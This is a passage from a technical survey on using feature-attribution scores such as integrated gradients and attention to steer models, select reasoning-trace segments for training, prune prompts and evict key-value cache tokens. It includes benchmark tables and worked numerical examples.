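The scorer is easy to swap because it affects only which tokens the method replaces. The table below shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on tests of truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and sticking to a supplied text (FaithEval). The number of tokens is the same in every row except the first.

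| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| Random choice | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
| IG | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

Choosing tokens at random gains 2.7 points, compared with 9.7 for IG, so most of the improvement depends on which tokens are chosen. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's main results give a different Toxigen score for the unsteered model (51.19), which would change the gains to 1.7 and 8.6 points. IG leads SmoothGrad by only 1.6 points on average and is slightly behind it on FaithEval. Each scorer was used to build only one vector, from 50 examples, so it is unclear whether this lead would hold with a different sample.

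These scores use only five steps, so they may approximate IG only roughly, but they were good enough to choose six tokens. Plain attention weights could not replace them, because the set of negative tokens would be empty.

### Training on part of a reasoning trace

Some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and developers train other models to imitate these traces. Much of the text is repetition or abandoned attempts. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, use IG to decide which parts to imitate. They split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", take the correct answer as the target, and compute two numbers for each segment of N tokens:

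strength = Σ |IG| / √N

consistency = |Σ IG| / Σ |IG|

A segment whose four tokens score 2, −1, 1.5 and −0.5 has a strength of 5/2 = 2.5 and a consistency of 2/5 = 0.4. Scores of 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 1 give the same strength but a consistency of 1. The policy takes the strongest segments until they account for 70% of the total strength, then drops those with a consistency above 0.8. The reasoning is that tokens whose scores all have the same sign often belong to shallow text, such as a restatement of a finished answer. The full trace stays in the model's context, but only the selected segments contribute to the training loss.

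The consistency cut-off is another obstacle to swapping scorers. Attention weights are all non-negative, so every segment would have a consistency of 1 and fail it.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and science benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while sampling draws each token according to its probability. The sampling scores are averages over several answers.

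| Trained on | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Random segments | 45.1 | 50.8 |
| Segments chosen by perplexity | 44.7 | 50.2 |
| Segments chosen by entropy | 44.5 | 51.2 |
| Everything up to the first correct answer | 46.2 | 51.0 |
| Tokens with the largest absolute IG | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Segments with high IG strength | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| The same, without very consistent ones | 46.9 | 51.7 |

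IG selection scores highest in both columns, but the margins are small. With sampling, it beats random selection by 0.9 points. The random control also kept fewer tokens. Both methods selected 33% of the segments, but those IG selected were longer than average and contained 45% of the tokens. Another policy, which keeps segments that directly raise the model's confidence in the correct answer, scored 44.7 and 50.3, but it selected only 24% of the segments.

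The greedy results look noisy. One of the six benchmarks, AIME24, has 30 problems, and the selectively trained model solved four more of them than the model trained on full traces. Those four problems add 2.2 points to the average, more than the total gain of 2.1. When Wang and colleagues split the traces using a different list of phrases, greedy accuracy rose from 46.9% to 51.5%, a larger change than they got from switching between any of the scorers in the table. Sampled accuracy fell from 51.7% to 51.5%.

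The scores also came from a larger, related model with 7 billion parameters. Even if they explained that model's answers perfectly, they would not explain the answers of the smaller model that learned from the selected text. The selection affects the smaller model, so it should be judged by how well the selected text teaches that model.

### Pruning a prompt

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on HotpotQA, where each question comes with several passages and the answer requires information from two of them. The model first answers with all the passages in the prompt. AT2 then scores each passage for that answer, the policy keeps the k highest-scoring passages, and the model answers again using only those.

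On 4,000 questions, pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with a separate linear model fitted to 32 ablations of each prompt. Removing all the distracting passages and leaving only the two relevant ones also improved the answers substantially.

The target is the model's own first answer. If a misleading passage made that answer wrong, a faithful scorer should rank the passage first, the policy will keep it, and the model will probably repeat the mistake. A search tool that ranks passages by similarity to the question could do better here, although its scores do not describe the model. Comparing AT2 with such a tool would show how much of the benefit requires attribution.

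### Evicting tokens from memory

A language model stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text. In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 48 GB, while the model's weights take about 7 GB. Eviction policies delete most of the cache, usually before the model has written any of its answer. Without an answer to use as the attribution target, they score stored tokens by how much they matter to the attention computation.

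SnapKV, a widely used method from 2024, scores each token by the attention it receives from the last few positions of the prompt. Its successors add the value vectors. Bouyahiaoui, Boutorh and colleagues (2026), in *SELKV*, multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, calculate the effect of removal exactly for one attention head. If a = Σ pᵢvᵢ is the head's output, deleting token j and rescaling the other weights gives (a − pⱼvⱼ)/(1 − pⱼ), so the output changes by

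pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) × (a − vⱼ)

The length of this change, squared and added up over the last eight queries, is the token's score.

In this invented example with one-dimensional values, the output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × length | Change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.38 |

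If the policy has to delete one token, it deletes C when scoring by attention, B when scoring by weight × length, and A when scoring by the exact formula. Only deleting A leaves the output at 2, because A's value equals the average that B and C produce without it.

Multiplying by length seems to add little in practice. Bouyahiaoui and colleagues kept 25% of the cache of Llama 3.1 8B on the 16 English datasets of LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. Their scorer averaged 39.69 when they deleted the other tokens, and SnapKV averaged 39.79. The complete SelKV method, which merges some of the discarded tokens into similar ones that it keeps, averaged 39.81.

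DropKV's gains are clearer. These are averages over 11 tasks from the RULER benchmark with texts of 128,000 tokens. Every method except the first kept 5% of the cache. CriticalKV and AnDPro are earlier methods that approximate the change in output.

| Method | Uses values | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | – | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| First and latest tokens only | no | 17.0 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
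| SnapKV | no | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| CriticalKV | yes | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| AnDPro | yes | 79.7 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| DropKV | yes | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

Almost all of DropKV's lead over SnapKV comes from two tasks that require finding a particular item in a long text. For Qwen2.5, accuracy on one of them rose from 16.4% to 81.6%. On LongBench, which is more varied, DropKV beat the best rival by only 0.7 to 0.9 points. CriticalKV also uses the value vectors but does worse than SnapKV on Llama, so how the values enter the score matters.

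Another approach follows attention over several steps. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) runs PageRank on the attention weights, much as PR-XAI does, and multiplies the result by the length of the value vector. With 75% of the cache removed, its two variants averaged 44.4 and 44.2 on LongBench for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 40.8 for SnapKV. For Gemma 3 12B, SnapKV scored higher (44.4) than both variants (43.3 and 44.2). No scorer in their tests was best for every model and budget.

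### Why the top k may not be the best set

All of these policies score each item and keep the highest, which can go wrong even if every score is reasonable. Suppose the output is

F = max(a, b) + 0.4c

with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The Shapley value gives a and b 0.5 each and c 0.4. IG gives the same scores if the gradient of the maximum is split equally when a and b are tied. A policy with a budget of two keeps a and b, for an output of 1. Keeping a and c would give 1.4. The inputs a and b are redundant, like two passages that state the same fact, and the scores cannot show that the second is worthless once the policy has the first.

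*Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) proposes rescoring the features after each selection. The algorithm computes IG, selects the top feature, and moves that feature's baseline to its actual value, then computes IG again for the remaining features. In the example, a tie-break selects a first. In the second round, a stays at 1 along the whole path, so raising b from 0 to 1 never changes the maximum. Feature b therefore scores 0 and c scores 0.4, so the policy selects c.

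Choosing 20 tokens this way with 50 steps per round takes 1,000 backward passes, compared with 50 for one ordinary map. Selecting five tokens per round reduces the number to 200, but the same round can select redundant tokens. Axiotis and colleagues also suggest replacing each integral with a single gradient at the current selection, which they found competitive and which requires less computation. This shortcut can miss inputs that affect the output only in combination. For xy + 0.3z with all inputs at 1, the gradients for x and y at the zero baseline are both 0, so the shortcut selects z first and ends with an output of 0.3. With full IG, x and y each start with an attribution of 0.5, so the algorithm keeps both and the output is 1.

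Re-scoring is suited to selection, not to dividing credit, because it gives the second copy of a fact nothing.

For cache eviction, Zhang and colleagues analyse when separate scores are good enough. Deleting a set of tokens with total attention P changes the output by

Σⱼ pⱼ(aⱼ′) / (1 − P), where aⱼ′ = a − vⱼ

When a policy deletes several tokens, changes to the output in opposite directions cancel. Suppose four tokens each have a weight of 0.01, and their differences a − vⱼ are 5, −5, 3 and 3. A policy that scores tokens separately and deletes two would choose the last two and change the output by about 0.06, although deleting the first two would change nothing. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so an exhaustive search is infeasible for a real cache.

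Such cancellation is limited if all the differences lie within 90 degrees of a common direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, selecting among low-attention tokens by their separate scores comes within a constant factor of the best set. The condition held in 77% to 91% of the cases they checked in three models. The guaranteed factor is loose, typically 10 to 12, but on sets small enough to search completely, the median change was at most 1.16 times the smallest possible. The restriction to low-attention tokens matters because two copies of a fact that each receive half of a head's attention would both score zero, as in attention self-repair, and a policy that deletes both loses the fact.

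One can also score the whole set. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Jacap*, start from an estimate of how much information about future queries passes through the retained tokens S. With some simplification it becomes

capacity(S) = ½ log det(I + Σ wᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ), with i running over S

Here uᵢ is the token's value vector, and the weight wᵢ depends on its attention and its key. The determinant grows faster when the vectors point in different directions, so a near-copy adds less than something new. Maximising this over all sets would take too long, so the practical algorithm scores each token once:

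scoreᵢ = wᵢuᵢᵀA⁻¹uᵢ, where A = I + Σ wⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ over all stored tokens

Suppose A and B are identical tokens with u = (1, 0) and w = 1, while C has u = (0, 1) and w = 0.6. The matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 1.6, so A and B each score 1/3 and C scores 0.375. With a budget of two, the policy keeps C and one copy, which is the best pair. With a budget of one, it keeps C, although either copy alone has a higher capacity (a determinant of 2, compared with 1.6 for C). This happens because each copy lowers the other's score, even when the policy deletes both.

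With 75% of the cache removed, Jacap averaged 46.5 on LongBench for Qwen3 8B and 48.9 for Qwen3 14B. CapKV, an earlier method with the same kind of objective but simpler weights, averaged 44.9 and 47.2. This comparison supports the new weights but doesn't show how much accounting for redundancy helps. On 30 competition problems, Jacap solved 53% and CapKV 73% with 8,192 tokens kept, while Jacap solved 30% and CapKV 20% with 2,048 tokens kept. These differences amount to only six and three problems, so they are weak evidence for either method.

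### What a gain on the task shows

A policy can improve performance on a task even if its scores describe the model badly. Some of the benefit may come from the action itself, as with the random tokens in GrAInS. The model may also do better because the action has changed its behaviour. Yang and colleagues report that deleting half the cache of Llama 3.1 8B with Jacap raised its LongBench average from 45.7 to 47.2. The entire increase came from one task, question classification, where accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.0%, while the average over the other 15 tasks fell by about 0.9 points. A selection that preserved the full model's behaviour would also have preserved its poor result on question classification.

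Comparing against random selections of the same size, as ICE does, would show how much the scores add to the effect of the action itself. Size should be measured in tokens, because selecting equal numbers of segments gave Wang and colleagues unequal amounts of text. Studies should also compare several scorers and put the same effort into tuning each one. Wang and colleagues chose a consistency cut-off of 0.8 after training models with different values, but they did not tune the rival scorers this way.

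Testing on held-out tasks guards against settings that suit only one dataset. Nguyen and colleagues built a steering vector from Toxigen and tested it on another set of prompts, where it reduced the toxicity score of Qwen2.5 7B from 4.18 to 1.15. The best of the other steering methods reduced it to 2.89. This is good evidence for GrAInS as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scorer because the methods also differed in other ways. Building vectors on Toxigen from tokens chosen at random, by gradient and by IG, then testing all three on the second dataset, would show whether IG's advantage transfers.

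If a scorer passes all these controls, its scores carry information that the action can use. Testing whether the scores are faithful requires comparing them with how the model responds to a change. Nguyen and colleagues did this by removing the selected tokens from TruthfulQA prompts. The model's preference for the better answer rose when they removed the tokens with the most negative scores and fell when they removed those with the most positive scores. Kim and Park kept the same number of cached tokens under several scorers and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the full model. PageRank moved them less than direct attention, recency, word frequency or random choice did, although the test covered only one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and one collection of essays.
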